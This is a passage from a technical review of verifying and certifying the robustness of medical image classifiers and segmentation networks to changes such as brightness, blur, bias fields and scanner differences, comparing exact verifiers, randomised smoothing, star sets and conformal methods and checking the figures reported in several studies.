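A 9-pixel blur covers more than a quarter of the width of these photographs, so many of the failures at that size may involve images that people could not read either. The verifier's speed is more relevant for medical use. Brückner and Lomuscio ran 6,000 queries on this network across all filters and strengths, and none reached the 30-minute limit.

They also tried an older encoding, which gives each pixel a separate range from the darkest to the brightest value in its neighbourhood. With this encoding, the verifier could not prove any photograph robust on any of their networks, even with the smallest filter. On ResNet-18, it reported counterexamples for all 50 photographs. But 32 of them were provably robust to box blur with the 3 × 3 filter, so the counterexamples for those 32 could not have been box-blurred images.

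Mixing a sharp image with a blurred one keeps each point sharp and adds a faint halo around it, whereas mild defocus spreads each point a little. To cover gradual defocus, a tester can verify the mixtures between each filter size and the next, which at least includes every size in the sequence.

For CT kernels, the mixture can be physically exact. Suppose a hospital has reconstructed one raw scan with a soft and a sharp kernel. The extra layer can then produce

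x′ = (1 − z)·x_soft + z·x_sharp

Filtered back-projection, the classical reconstruction algorithm, is linear in its kernel, so this mixture is the image that the scanner would compute, before any rounding or cut-off, with the same mixture of the two kernels. The tester needs only the two real reconstructions and does not have to simulate blur. Iterative and deep learning methods are not linear, so a mixture of two of their reconstructions may not be an image that the scanner could produce, although the two end points are.

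### Gamma, rotation and scaling

Some changes make a pixel's brightness follow a curve, which a linear layer can't reproduce exactly. A verifier can enclose the curve between two straight lines and treat the gap as a small independent error:

x′ᵢ = kᵢ·p + dᵢ + eᵢ

The parameter p is shared by all pixels, kᵢ and dᵢ are fixed, and only eᵢ varies from pixel to pixel.

This helps considerably with gamma. For a pixel of 0.5 and a gamma between 0.8 and 1.2, the altered brightness lies between 0.435 and 0.574. VeriVITAL's documentation gives each pixel this whole range, a width of 0.139. The straight line between the two end points differs from the true curve by at most about 0.005, so nearly all the variation can stay in the shared parameter. Halving the range of gamma cuts the error to about a quarter. The same error term can cover the rounding of a shifted image to whole grey levels, which changes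 a pixel by at most half a level, or 0.002.

Rotation and scaling are harder. Scaling matters for skin photographs because the distance between camera and mole varies. Both changes take a pixel's new brightness from a point that usually lies between the original pixels, so the software interpolates from the pixels around that point. As the rotation angle grows, the point moves along an arc past one pixel after another, and the curve of brightness against angle bends each time. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a rotation of one degree moves a point at the edge by about two pixels. The verifier must therefore divide the range of angles into small steps and enclose the curves separately in each. Brückner and Lomuscio contrast their simple layer with the special algorithms that such geometric changes require.

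A sideways shift by part of a pixel is an exception. With linear interpolation, a shift of d pixels gives the new value (1 − d)·xᵢ + d·xᵢ₊₁, so the extra layer can represent any shift between 0 and 1 pixel exactly.

### Do brightness shifts expose more failures than pixel noise?

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, at Vanderbilt University, compared brightness shifts with L-infinity changes on medical images. They used skin photographs from DermaMNIST and chest X-rays with or without pneumonia from PneumoniaMNIST, all at 28 by 28 pixels. For each collection, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 units and a small convolutional network. The chest X-ray networks were correct on about 83 per cent of test images. They then ran Marabou and α,β-CROWN on 20 correctly classified images for each of four perturbation sets: two sizes of L-infinity ball and two of brightness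 shift.

The 640 runs ended in 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 undecided cases. Adding up the values in their chart by type of change gives these totals:

| Change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels | 248 | 39 | 33 |
| Brightness, up to 5 or 10 grey levels | 168 | 106 | 46 |

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than L-infinity changes and make verification harder. But most of their comparisons are between a large brightness shift and a small L-infinity change. Their main example is the convolutional network for chest X-rays, which had 23 counterexamples for brightness and one for L-infinity. The brightness shifts in that example were up to 5 and 10 grey levels, while the L-infinity changes were apparently only up to 1 and 3.

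At equal size, the conclusion cannot hold. Shifting every pixel by the same 5 levels is one of the changes that an L-infinity ball of 5 levels allows. Every counterexample for brightness is therefore also a counterexample for the ball, and the ball must have at least as many true failures on the same images. The chart appears to contain only one matched size, 5 grey levels on the skin images. Each row covers 40 runs, two per image:

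| Network and change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, L-infinity | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Fully connected, brightness | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Convolutional, L-infinity | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| Convolutional, brightness | 8 | 21 | 11 |

For the convolutional network, the verifiers found more counterexamples under brightness changes than in the L-infinity ball. But they left 22 of the L-infinity runs undecided, and those runs could easily contain enough counterexamples to make up the difference. They left half as many brightness runs undecided, so at this size brightness was easier to verify than the L-infinity ball, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

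The numbers for the fully connected network cannot all be right if both sets used the same images. A proof for the ball also covers brightness, so 34 proofs allow at most six brightness failures, but the chart shows seven. The number of failures should also be even, because DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam report that the two verifiers agreed whenever both reached a decision, and with nothing undecided, each failing image should count twice. Their separate comparison of the two tools also gives different totals: 406 proofs, 160 counterexamples and 74 undecided cases. The discrepancies are small, but at least one count must be wrong.

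Testers can use the same logic to check a verification set-up. If a tool proves an image robust for an L-infinity ball and then finds a brightness counterexample of the same size or smaller, the specification, the extra layer or the verifier contains an error, unless rounding explains the conflict. Brightness counterexamples can also settle undecided L-infinity runs without extra computation.

Two of the study's findings do not depend on the unequal sizes. First, Marabou left 71 of its 320 runs undecided with a limit of 120 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of these, 62 with a counterexample. Second, the convolutional network for skin images was fragile, although its training had included random changes of brightness and contrast. For brightness shifts of up to 10 grey levels, about 4 per cent of the range, neither tool proved any image robust, and 26 of the 40 runs ended in a counterexample.

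The 46 undecided brightness runs are surprising for such small networks. When only one number varies, the margin of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a verifier can check each linear piece in turn. Brückner and Lomuscio had no undecided runs on a far larger network. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam do not describe how they made the pixels change together, which they say is difficult in standard verification software. Their encoding may therefore have caused some of the undecided runs. Rerunning the queries with a layer that takes the brightness change as its only input would test this.

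## Guarantees for large networks and three-dimensional scans

Exact verifiers cannot handle many of the networks that outline organs and tumours. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*) tried two, α,β-CROWN and NNV, on a network that outlines the lungs in chest X-rays. Both ran out of memory on a computer with 512 gigabytes. Statistical methods can handle such networks because they only need to run the network many times, without analysing its formula, but they give a weaker guarantee.

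### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote among noisy copies of an image that Xin and colleagues used on skin lesions, builds a new classifier around an existing network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner of this vote stays the same for every image within a distance R of the original:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

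This is the radius formula from cost-sensitive smoothing, where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the winner's share of the votes, and all the remaining votes go to a single competitor. Distance is again Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), with brightness running from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, the radius R is 0.32.

The proof considers the worst network that could have produced these votes. If an altered image lies at a distance d from the original, its cloud of noisy copies is the original cloud moved by d. The winning class loses the most votes if the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to this movement. Even then, the class keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the votes, which falls to one half exactly when d reaches R. In the example, it keeps at least 74 per cent when d is R/2. The proof uses only the votes, so it holds for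 a network of any size or design. *RRISE* (2026) points out that it also holds whatever caused the change to the image.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winning class and 100,000 fresh ones to calculate a cautious lower limit for p. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the procedure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of returning a false radius. This chance comes from the random sampling of noise, not from differences between patients or scanners. If a tester certifies 1,000 images, at most one certificate will be false on average.

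The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network may still change its answer on an image well inside the radius, so a hospital gets the guarantee only if it runs the vote for every patient. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, a vote among 100 noisy copies of an image took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of everyday photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. The program may also abstain on an altered image inside the certified radius, because the winning class there may have barely more than half the votes. The specification must therefore allow "cannot be read" as an answer.

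Noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67 per cent of images correctly, and 49 per cent were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified 44 per cent correctly, and 12 per cent were certified at a radius of 3. Accuracy may fall further on medical images, because noise can hide a small or faint lesion.

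### Certified outlines of organs and lesions

A network that outlines a lesion makes a separate decision for every pixel, so an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels needs 262,144 certificates. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, about 260 could be false. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), applying the ordinary method to every pixel would take too many noisy copies of the image.

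*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) explains the usual solution, which is to certify a pixel only if one label has more than a fixed share of the votes, and to abstain on the rest. All certified pixels have the same radius, which is 0.67σ for a threshold of 75 per cent. The program also makes the statistical test stricter to allow for the number of pixels. With 100 noisy copies, a single pixel needs 89 matching votes to show that the true share is above 75 per cent, but each pixel needs 97 under the simplest correction for 262,144 pixels.

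The same group reported the first certified outlines for medical images in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023). They used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before outlining the organ or lesion. The diffusion model had learned from everyday photographs but also worked on medical images. The outlining network therefore did not have to train on noisy images. Such training had lowered its overlap with expert outlines of the lungs from 0.97 to 0.91 on unaltered X-rays.

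The table shows the certified overlap (the Dice coefficient) for their best network.

| Structure | R = 0.17 | R = 0.34 | R = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Collarbones | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Skin lesions | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

At the largest radius, an earlier method without the diffusion model scored 0.07 for the lungs and zero for skin lesions. On colonoscopy images, which were harder, one result was 0.45, compared with 0.15 for the earlier method.

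The scores overstate the quality of the outlines because they exclude every pixel on which the program abstained. At the largest radius, these made up 12 per cent of the pixels in the X-rays and 6 per cent in the skin photographs. The losses are greatest for small structures such as the collarbones, and the same may well be true of small tumours. Laousy and colleagues also note that noise removal may blur the borders of skin lesions, and an error in the border changes the measured diameter.

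Later work has extended certification to other outputs and sought faster methods. *CalCErt* (2026) certifies whether a medical classifier's confidence stays well calibrated when someone alters the image, which it describes as a previously unexplored problem in medical imaging. ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, presents certificates for outlines from 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can never change by more than the image does. One run of such a classifier is enough to certify its answer, because if the margin is m, no change shorter than m/√2 can alter the answer. The certificates for outlines can also put an upper bound on the total damage, such as the fall in pixel accuracy under any change of length 0.25. However, the constraint makes networks less accurate, and Laousy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such networks did not scale to large collections of images.

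### Why the radius is too short for a change of exposure

Suppose that a longer exposure brightens every pixel of a 224-by-224 grey image by 5 of the 255 grey levels. The Euclidean length of this change is

√(224² × (5/255)²) = 224 × 5/255 = 4.39

The certified radius R is largest when the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label. With 100,000 copies and 99.9 per cent confidence, the lower limit for p is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. Even with σ = 1, which equals the whole range from black to white, the certificate does not cover the change. With σ = 0.25, it covers a shift of at most 1.1 grey levels.

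Using more copies helps very little. Covering the 5-level shift with σ = 1 would take about 1.2 million copies, and the classifier would have to give them all the same label. At the speed Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet (110 seconds per 100,000 copies), this would take over 20 minutes per image.

The length of a brightness shift also grows with the width of the image. A 5-level shift has a length of 0.55 in an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which a σ of 0.15 could cover, but a length of 10.0 in an X-ray of 512 by 512. The largest radius in the medical outlines, 0.67, covers a uniform shift of only a third of a grey level in the X-rays and less than a quarter in the colour photographs of skin. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can also tolerate stronger noise, because their content remains recognisable. This may be true of a large mass, but probably not of calcifications a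 few pixels wide.

A longer radius would create a different problem, because it could allow changes that add or erase a small lesion. A radius of 4.39, for example, allows any 19 pixels to turn from black to white. A network that gives the same answer for every change within that radius could be failing to respond to the lesion at all.

### Adding noise to the settings instead of the pixels

The theorem also applies to a function whose input is a brightness setting. For each copy, the program then picks a random amount and shifts all the pixels by it. If σ is 4 grey levels and the lower limit for p is 0.9, R is 4 × 1.28, or 5.1 grey levels, which covers the 5-level shift. The size of the image no longer matters, because only one number varies. About 1,000 copies are enough if about 930 receive the same label.

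This is exact only if two changes in a row amount to one change of the same kind. Brightness shifts meet this condition, since a shift of 3 followed by a shift of 2 is a shift of 5. Gamma values multiply when applied in succession, so the program has to draw the logarithm of gamma instead. Polynomial bias fields don't meet the condition, because the product of two third-order polynomials has order six. The tester can fix this by making the logarithm of the field a polynomial, since logarithms add when fields multiply.

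When pixel values are cut off at the limits of their range, the noisy copies of an image differ from those the theorem assumes. For example, if overexposure has turned part of a melanoma pure white, darkening the image will not bring back the lost detail. Rotation causes a similar difficulty because the software interpolates between pixels twice. Certificates for such changes need an extra bound on the resulting error.

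Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, describe transformation-specific certificates as interpretable but restricted to changes chosen in advance. The restriction is hardly a drawback for a tester, whose specification has to name the changes anyway. Their own method instead learns the changes from data. It finds the 500 training images most similar to the input, calculates the main directions in which they differ, and adds noise only along these directions. The certified set is an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where similar images vary most.

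The tests used everyday images and faces, not medical images. For a network that detects smiles, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 92 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary smoothing. However, the same σ means different amounts of noise in the two methods, so the gap is not a fair measure of the improvement.

In a medical archive, the most similar images would usually come from other patients, so their differences would mix anatomy and disease with scanner effects. Niazi and colleagues even give a lesion growing or shrinking as an example of a change to cover. A tester interested in scanners could instead take the directions from repeated images of the same slide or phantom. The certificate also assumes that the noise still follows the directions calculated for the original image, but a hospital that receives only the altered image would have to calculate new ones.

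### Star sets

Star sets are a way of proving properties without relying on random samples. A star set describes infinitely many images through an anchor image c, generator images v₁ to v_m, and linear conditions on the coefficients α:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, with Pα ≤ q

For a brightness shift, the anchor is the original image, the only generator is an image whose pixels all equal 1, and the conditions limit α₁ to a range such as −0.02 to 0.02. If every pixel can change independently, each pixel needs its own generator.

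A linear layer transforms the anchor and the generators separately, without any loss of precision. A ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative needs a new coefficient, β. Suppose its input is −1 + α, with α between −2 and 2. The verifier replaces the output with β and adds three conditions:

β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α, β ≤ (α + 2)/4

The last condition is the upper line from linear relaxation. The first two are both lower lines, so the verifier does not have to choose a single slope. After the last layer, the verifier solves linear programs to find the lowest and highest values of each output.

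Making the anchor and generators three-dimensional extends the method to CT and MRI volumes. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) include this extension in the latest version of NNV under the name VolumeStar. They present it as suitable for video and medical volumes but tested it on four-frame videos of handwritten digits. It proved 7 of 10 videos robust to changes of up to three grey levels per pixel, in about 36 seconds on average, and left the other three undecided. More frames or larger images require more memory and time.

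Medical results are scarce. *FMitF*, a project poster by Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024), announces the verification of networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional MRI but gives no numerical results.

### The kidney study

*Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) reports the most detailed published test on medical volumes. TensorStars are star sets for three-dimensional images. The researchers trained a network to outline kidneys on 30 CT scans, each reduced to 32 by 32 by 32 voxels. If a scan spans 40 centimetres, each voxel is more than a centimetre wide, which is larger than many early tumours. Even with scans this small, the network had about 460,000 ReLU operations.

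They measured fragility as

fragility = voxels whose label can change / voxels labelled as kidney in the original scan

Dividing by all voxels would make almost any network look robust, because the kidneys fill less than 1 per cent of the volume. Fragility can exceed 1 if many background voxels can change to kidney.

Stuart and Duggirala report that altering under 3 per cent of the input voxels can change up to 20 per cent of the output, a share measured against the size of the kidney rather than the whole output. The three scans had between 74 and 173 kidney voxels, so this is about 15 to 35 changed voxels. The highest fragility in their detailed results was 33 per cent, for beam hardening, an X-ray effect that makes the centre of a CT slice too dark. Altering a small patch of voxels gave up to 28 per cent, and darkening bright voxels up to 25 per cent.

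Some of these changes were severe. The paper describes the darkening as a reduction of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, but in its worked example, a voxel with a brightness of 200 ends up between 0 and 1, which is almost black. The sets were also narrow. In the beam-hardening tests that finished, the centre of one slice darkened by 50 to 51 units. The computer ran out of memory when the range was widened to 50 to 150 units over several slices.

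In most of the tests that finished, nearly all the fragile voxels had the wrong label for every scan in the set, so running the network once on any altered scan would have revealed these errors. The verifier was mainly useful for proving that no other voxel could change its label.

A proof took between 44 minutes and 159 hours on a computer with 32 processor cores, and some tests did not finish within a week. The researchers had already made the software about ten times faster by using a graphics processor and running calculations in parallel. A full scan of 512 by 512 by 512 voxels is 4,096 times larger, and Stuart and Duggirala estimate that efficiency must improve at least a thousandfold to handle it. Verifying a network that classifies only a small cube around a lung nodule would be more realistic, but the proof would not cover the program that finds the nodule.

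### The conformal mode of NNV3

If a proof would take too long, NNV3 can estimate the range of outputs from random samples. It uses conformal inference, a statistical method that sets a limit from ranked errors. Hashemi and colleagues describe a version for networks that outline organs:

1. Draw 4,000 altered images at random from the perturbation set, run the network on them, and enclose the outputs in a simple shape.
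2. Draw another 8,000 altered images and measure how far each output lies outside the shape.
3. Rank these distances and enlarge the shape by the second largest.
4. Check which labels are possible for each pixel within the enlarged shape.

In the NNV3 test, the resulting guarantee was at least 99.9 per cent confidence that at least 99.9 per cent of new altered images, drawn at random from the same distribution, would give an output inside the enlarged shape. The confidence level allows for the chance that the calibration images, which were used to set the limit, were unrepresentative. Neither figure is the probability that the diagnosis is right.

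This is weaker than a proof because up to one altered image in 1,000 may give an output outside the shape, and the guarantee holds even if that output is a missed cancer. NNV3 nevertheless reports a successful result as "unsatisfiable", the same word it uses for a proof.

As with the coefficients of a bias field, independent sampling can miss the changes that matter most. In one test on lung X-rays, Hashemi and colleagues let 15,726 bright pixels darken independently. If each pixel's darkening is drawn uniformly from the allowed range, the average over so many pixels will almost always lie within 1 per cent of the range's width from its midpoint. The sample will therefore almost never include an image in which all the pixels darken together, as they would at a lower exposure. A tester can include such images by drawing a few exposure settings at random and calculating the altered image from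 them.

The method's main advantage is speed. For the lung network, which has 14.8 million parameters, the analysis took 5.6 minutes per image on average, with 99.9 per cent coverage and 99.7 per cent confidence. Tumlin and colleagues tested the conformal mode of NNV3 on an object detector, using 9,230 calibration images for each of three properties. Each run took about two minutes. Unlike smoothing, the method also gives a probabilistic guarantee for the original network.

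On street scenes, the conformal method of Hashemi and colleagues left less than 0.1 per cent of pixels uncertified, while two smoothing methods left between 5 and 39 per cent. The difference is partly due to the conformal method's weaker guarantee, which covers most randomly drawn images, whereas smoothing covers every image within the radius. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ.

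For a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a melanoma keeps its malignant label, it is enough to count failures among random versions of the image, as is done for probabilistic robustness. If 9,230 random versions produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.075 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. The conformal method is more useful when thousands of pixels must keep their labels at once.

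### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Guarantee | Network size | Kind of variation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | Proof for every image in the set | Up to 138 million parameters in the 2026 competition, for some properties | Pixel ranges, or settings through an extra layer | Often minutes, but may end without an answer |
| Smoothing with pixel noise | Every change within the radius, with stated confidence; smoothed classifier only | No fixed limit; tested with over a billion parameters, including the diffusion model | Any pattern, but only very small changes | 110 seconds per ImageNet image |
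| Smoothing over settings | Every setting within the radius, with stated confidence; smoothed classifier only | No fixed limit | Changes that combine exactly, such as brightness without cut-offs | About 1,000 runs in the brightness example |
| Star sets on volumes | Proof for every scan in the set | About 460,000 ReLU operations, 32 × 32 × 32 voxels | Weighted sums of fixed patterns, such as beam hardening | 44 minutes to 159 hours per proof |
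| Conformal mode | Most randomly drawn images, with stated confidence | Tested with 66 million parameters | Any change the tester can simulate | About 2 to 18 minutes |

The choice also depends on whether the tester can change or inspect the product. Smoothing requires the manufacturer to build the vote into the software, and exact verifiers and star sets require access to the network's weights. A hospital testing a closed commercial program can usually only feed in images and read the results. It can still count failures among random versions of an image, and it can use the conformal method if the program reports numerical scores.

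## What a proof leaves open

A proof covers every image in a stated set, but that set is built around one patient whose diagnosis is already known. A hospital needs assurance about new patients, whose images may come from machines the set does not account for.

### From certified images to new patients

Suppose a tester draws 200 cancers at random from a screening archive, and a verifier proves that each one stays flagged at every exposure in the set. By the 3/n rule, up to 1.5 per cent of cancers could still go unflagged at one or more of those exposures. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used 20 images for each configuration. Even if all 20 had passed, the failure rate could have been as high as 14 per cent, and they acknowledge that the sample is probably too small for strong claims about a wider population.

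These limits apply only to patients like those in the sample, and an archive contains only cancers that were eventually found. Widening the perturbation set does not extend the limits to other patients, because their tumours also differ in size, shape and position.

A tester also cannot demand that a classifier be robust at every possible image. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this global robustness and leave it out of their overview. No useful classifier can have it in its simplest form. If a photograph of a melanoma gradually changes into one of a mole, the classifier has to switch labels somewhere along the way, and it is not robust at the images next to that point.

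A proof also applies to only one trained network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random numbers used in training. All ten reached about 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to certify 100 images for each network. At one perturbation size, 0.007, the certified share averaged 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

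The standard deviation of 28.9 points makes the networks look more different than they are. The average certified share fell from 81.6 to 22.3 per cent when the perturbation size rose from 0.006 to 0.008, so a network that tolerated slightly larger changes than the others would have scored far higher. At that rate, 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001, or one seventh, in the size of change a network tolerates. A manufacturer should therefore report the certified share at several perturbation sizes.

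A tester may choose the best of ten networks, but then needs new images to estimate the chosen network's certified share. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars. With only 50 images in each half, chance could explain much of the weaker correlation.

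The best way to address the sampling problem is to run the verifier on each new patient's image. This requires the looser form of local robustness, which can be checked without knowing the diagnosis. A screening service could send every case without a proof to a second reader. Each proof would apply to the actual patient, but it would show only that a different exposure within the set would not have changed the classifier's answer.

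### A tumour missed at every setting

If the threshold is 23 and a verifier proves that a cancer's score stays between 5 and 12 at every exposure, the network's decision never changes, but it always misses the cancer. Some official definitions would count this network as robust. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* quotes a draft international standard in which robustness is the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". A network that is right for 60 per cent of patients meets that definition if it is right for 60 per cent at every exposure.

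The remedy is to report verified-robust accuracy. Applied to cancers alone, this is the share of all cancers that are both flagged and certified. Suppose the network flags 84 of 100 cancers. The verifier proves that 76 of these stay flagged, finds counterexamples for five and leaves three undecided. The certified share of flagged cancers could correctly be reported as 90 per cent, but if every patient were imaged at her least favourable setting, sensitivity would be between 76 and 79 per cent, depending on the three undecided cases.

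A proof that the network misses a tumour at every exposure within the stated limits is still useful to a developer. It shows that retaking the image at another exposure in that range would not correct the error, so either the network needs better training or a doctor has to catch that kind of tumour.

### No formula for another machine

The perturbation sets in most proofs describe changes such as brightness, blur or a bias field. A different machine changes the image in ways that nobody can calculate from the image alone. Rueckert and Schnabel (2019), in *Model-Based and Data-Driven Strategies in Medical Image Computing*, write the measurement as

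y = A(x) + ε

Here x is the ideal image of the patient, A is the physics of the scanner, ε is noise and y is the raw data. A second machine has a different A, different noise and different software. To calculate the second machine's image from the first machine's, a program would have to recover x. Rueckert and Schnabel explain that this is usually ill-posed, because the data do not determine a single reliable answer.

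If a coarse detector averages two neighbouring strips of tissue and records 0.5, the strips' true values could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.3 and 0.7. A finer detector would show an even surface in the first case and an edge in the second. The coarse image is the same for both, so no formula can determine from it which case is correct.

The largest differences between machines may lie outside any perturbation set a tester defines. The program in the Swiss screening study gave cancers on Philips images much lower scores than cancers on Siemens images. A proof covering every brightness shift of a Siemens image would not have ruled out this difference.

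Making the set larger does not solve the problem, because an L-infinity ball wide enough to contain the second machine's image may also contain images in which the lesion has disappeared. A large smoothing radius may also include such images.

### Learned perturbation sets

A neural network can learn from examples what a formula cannot express. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generator, a network that produces altered versions of an image, and place it in front of the classifier. Besides the image x, the generator G receives a short list of numbers z that controls the alteration. The perturbation set is

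S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Two further networks, μ and σ, set the typical alteration for this image and the spread around it, and δ limits how far z may move from the typical value. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network whose only varying input is z. The generator plays the same role as the extra layer for a bias field, but its behaviour is learned in training rather than set by physics.

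Generators often end with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1, whereas many verifiers are built for ReLU units. Wu and colleagues enclose the curve between straight lines. If this produces a counterexample that is not a counterexample for the real network, their program tightens the lines around that point and repeats the check. In their tests, it certified more cases than existing verifiers. The images were handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, with changes such as blur, contrast and fog.

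The proof's usefulness depends on how accurate the generator is. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that if training goes well enough, for most real pairs of images some allowed z brings the generator's output within a distance β of the second image. Part of the guarantee is therefore statistical, and the remaining difference may include the detail that matters. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an error of 0.01 at every pixel has a Euclidean length of 2.24. Erasing ten pixels of calcification that are 0.3 brighter than their surroundings produces an error with a length of only 0.95. A generator with a small overall error could therefore leave out the calcification.

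A poor generator can also make a classifier look better than it is, because almost any classifier will pass if the generator produces near copies of the original image. Wu and colleagues point out that when verification fails, a person can inspect the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful verification produces no counterexample to inspect.

Testers can check the generator directly if they have real pairs that it did not train on. For each pair, they search for the allowed z that best reproduces the second image, then measure the remaining difference inside the lesion and over the whole image. Pathologists can obtain such pairs by rescanning slides, as in the SCORPION collection. Mammography has few pairs because taking a second image exposes the patient to more radiation. A generator trained on unpaired images can learn how each machine's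 images generally look, but those images don't show how a particular tumour would look on the other machine.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents the same method, says that mismatches between specification and reality are common in formal verification and often unavoidable. It recommends that people check both the learned changes and the counterexamples. It also notes that the method can only verify classifiers smaller than popular designs such as ResNet.

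Network size may be less of an obstacle to verification when the generator has few inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that joins a generator of road images to a second network, which estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. The images are at most 64 by 64 pixels.

### Would an expert call it a failure?

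A counterexample is a real failure only if the altered image still shows the original diagnosis. No formula defines what an expert would see, so a verifier cannot check this. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on digits and small everyday photographs and measured how often a person would accept the network's new label. For example, a slightly altered 0 may look like a 6, so a network that answers "6" has made no obvious mistake.

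The researchers had too many counterexamples to inspect by hand, so they used a group of other networks in place of the expert. They accepted a label if at least three of nine networks assigned it to a digit, or at least four of 13 assigned it to a photograph. The researchers then checked the results for one digit network and one photograph network themselves.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
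| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| New label acceptable to the group of networks | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| New label acceptable to the researchers | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |
| Acceptable to both | 35 | 8 |

The paper reports 12.86 per cent for the researchers' check of the digits, but its counts give 11.4 per cent. Either way, about nine in ten counterexamples were genuine failures. This is good evidence against dismissing a verifier's counterexamples as artefacts, at least for small pixel changes.

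The networks were a poor substitute for people. Among the images on which the researchers accepted the new label, the networks identified fewer than half of the digits and fewer than a quarter of the photographs. Networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes, so a hospital should not use a group of classifiers to decide which counterexamples its doctors see.

Afzal and colleagues also changed the specification. For each original digit, they allowed every label that the group of networks had accepted, and used the verifier to search only for counterexamples with labels outside that list. The share of counterexamples that people considered acceptable fell to 3.2 per cent. The number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307 of about 1,000, so the strict specification accounted for only a few of the failed proofs.

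If someone alters a 0 until it looks like a 6, "6" becomes a reasonable answer, but a melanoma remains a melanoma however the photograph changes. An expert therefore has to judge whether the altered image still contains enough information to recognise it. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam leave expert review of their medical counterexamples to future work. In such a review, several doctors could diagnose a mix of counterexamples and original images without knowing which are which. If most doctors who recognised the cancer in the original also recognise it in the altered version, the network has failed.

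The doctors should also see some images from the successful proofs, because a verifier reports no counterexample when the network keeps its label on an image that no longer supports it. Afzal and colleagues did not look for this opposite error. For a proof over an exposure range, the tester can show the doctors the darkest and brightest versions and ask whether they can still read them.

### From 784 pixels to 14 million

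DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used medical images of 28 by 28 pixels in their verification. A mammography detector of about 24 by 29 centimetres with 70-micrometre pixels produces an image with about 18,000 times as many pixels. The table shows how much detail would remain after shrinking that image.

| Image | Pixels | Width covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 8.6 mm |
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 1.1 mm |
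| Full mammogram, about 3,400 × 4,100 | about 14 million | 0.07 mm |

At the smallest image size, a one-centimetre tumour fills about one pixel. At the middle size, a calcification of a fifth of a millimetre is far smaller than a pixel and would probably vanish. A proof about a network that uses such images may be correct even if the network could not detect many early cancers.

Verifiers have handled larger inputs, but rarely. All but two of the benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues' overview for the 2026 competition have at most about 12,000 varying inputs. The two vision transformers in the competition's robustness benchmark for small photographs have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. Many foundation models used in pathology are also transformers, but they have hundreds of millions of parameters.

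The verification problem is much smaller when a perturbation has few settings, which is how VeriNetBF could analyse networks with millions of parameters. If only exposure varies, even a full mammogram has just one varying input. But the network still has to process all 14 million pixels, so memory and the number of undecided units remain obstacles.

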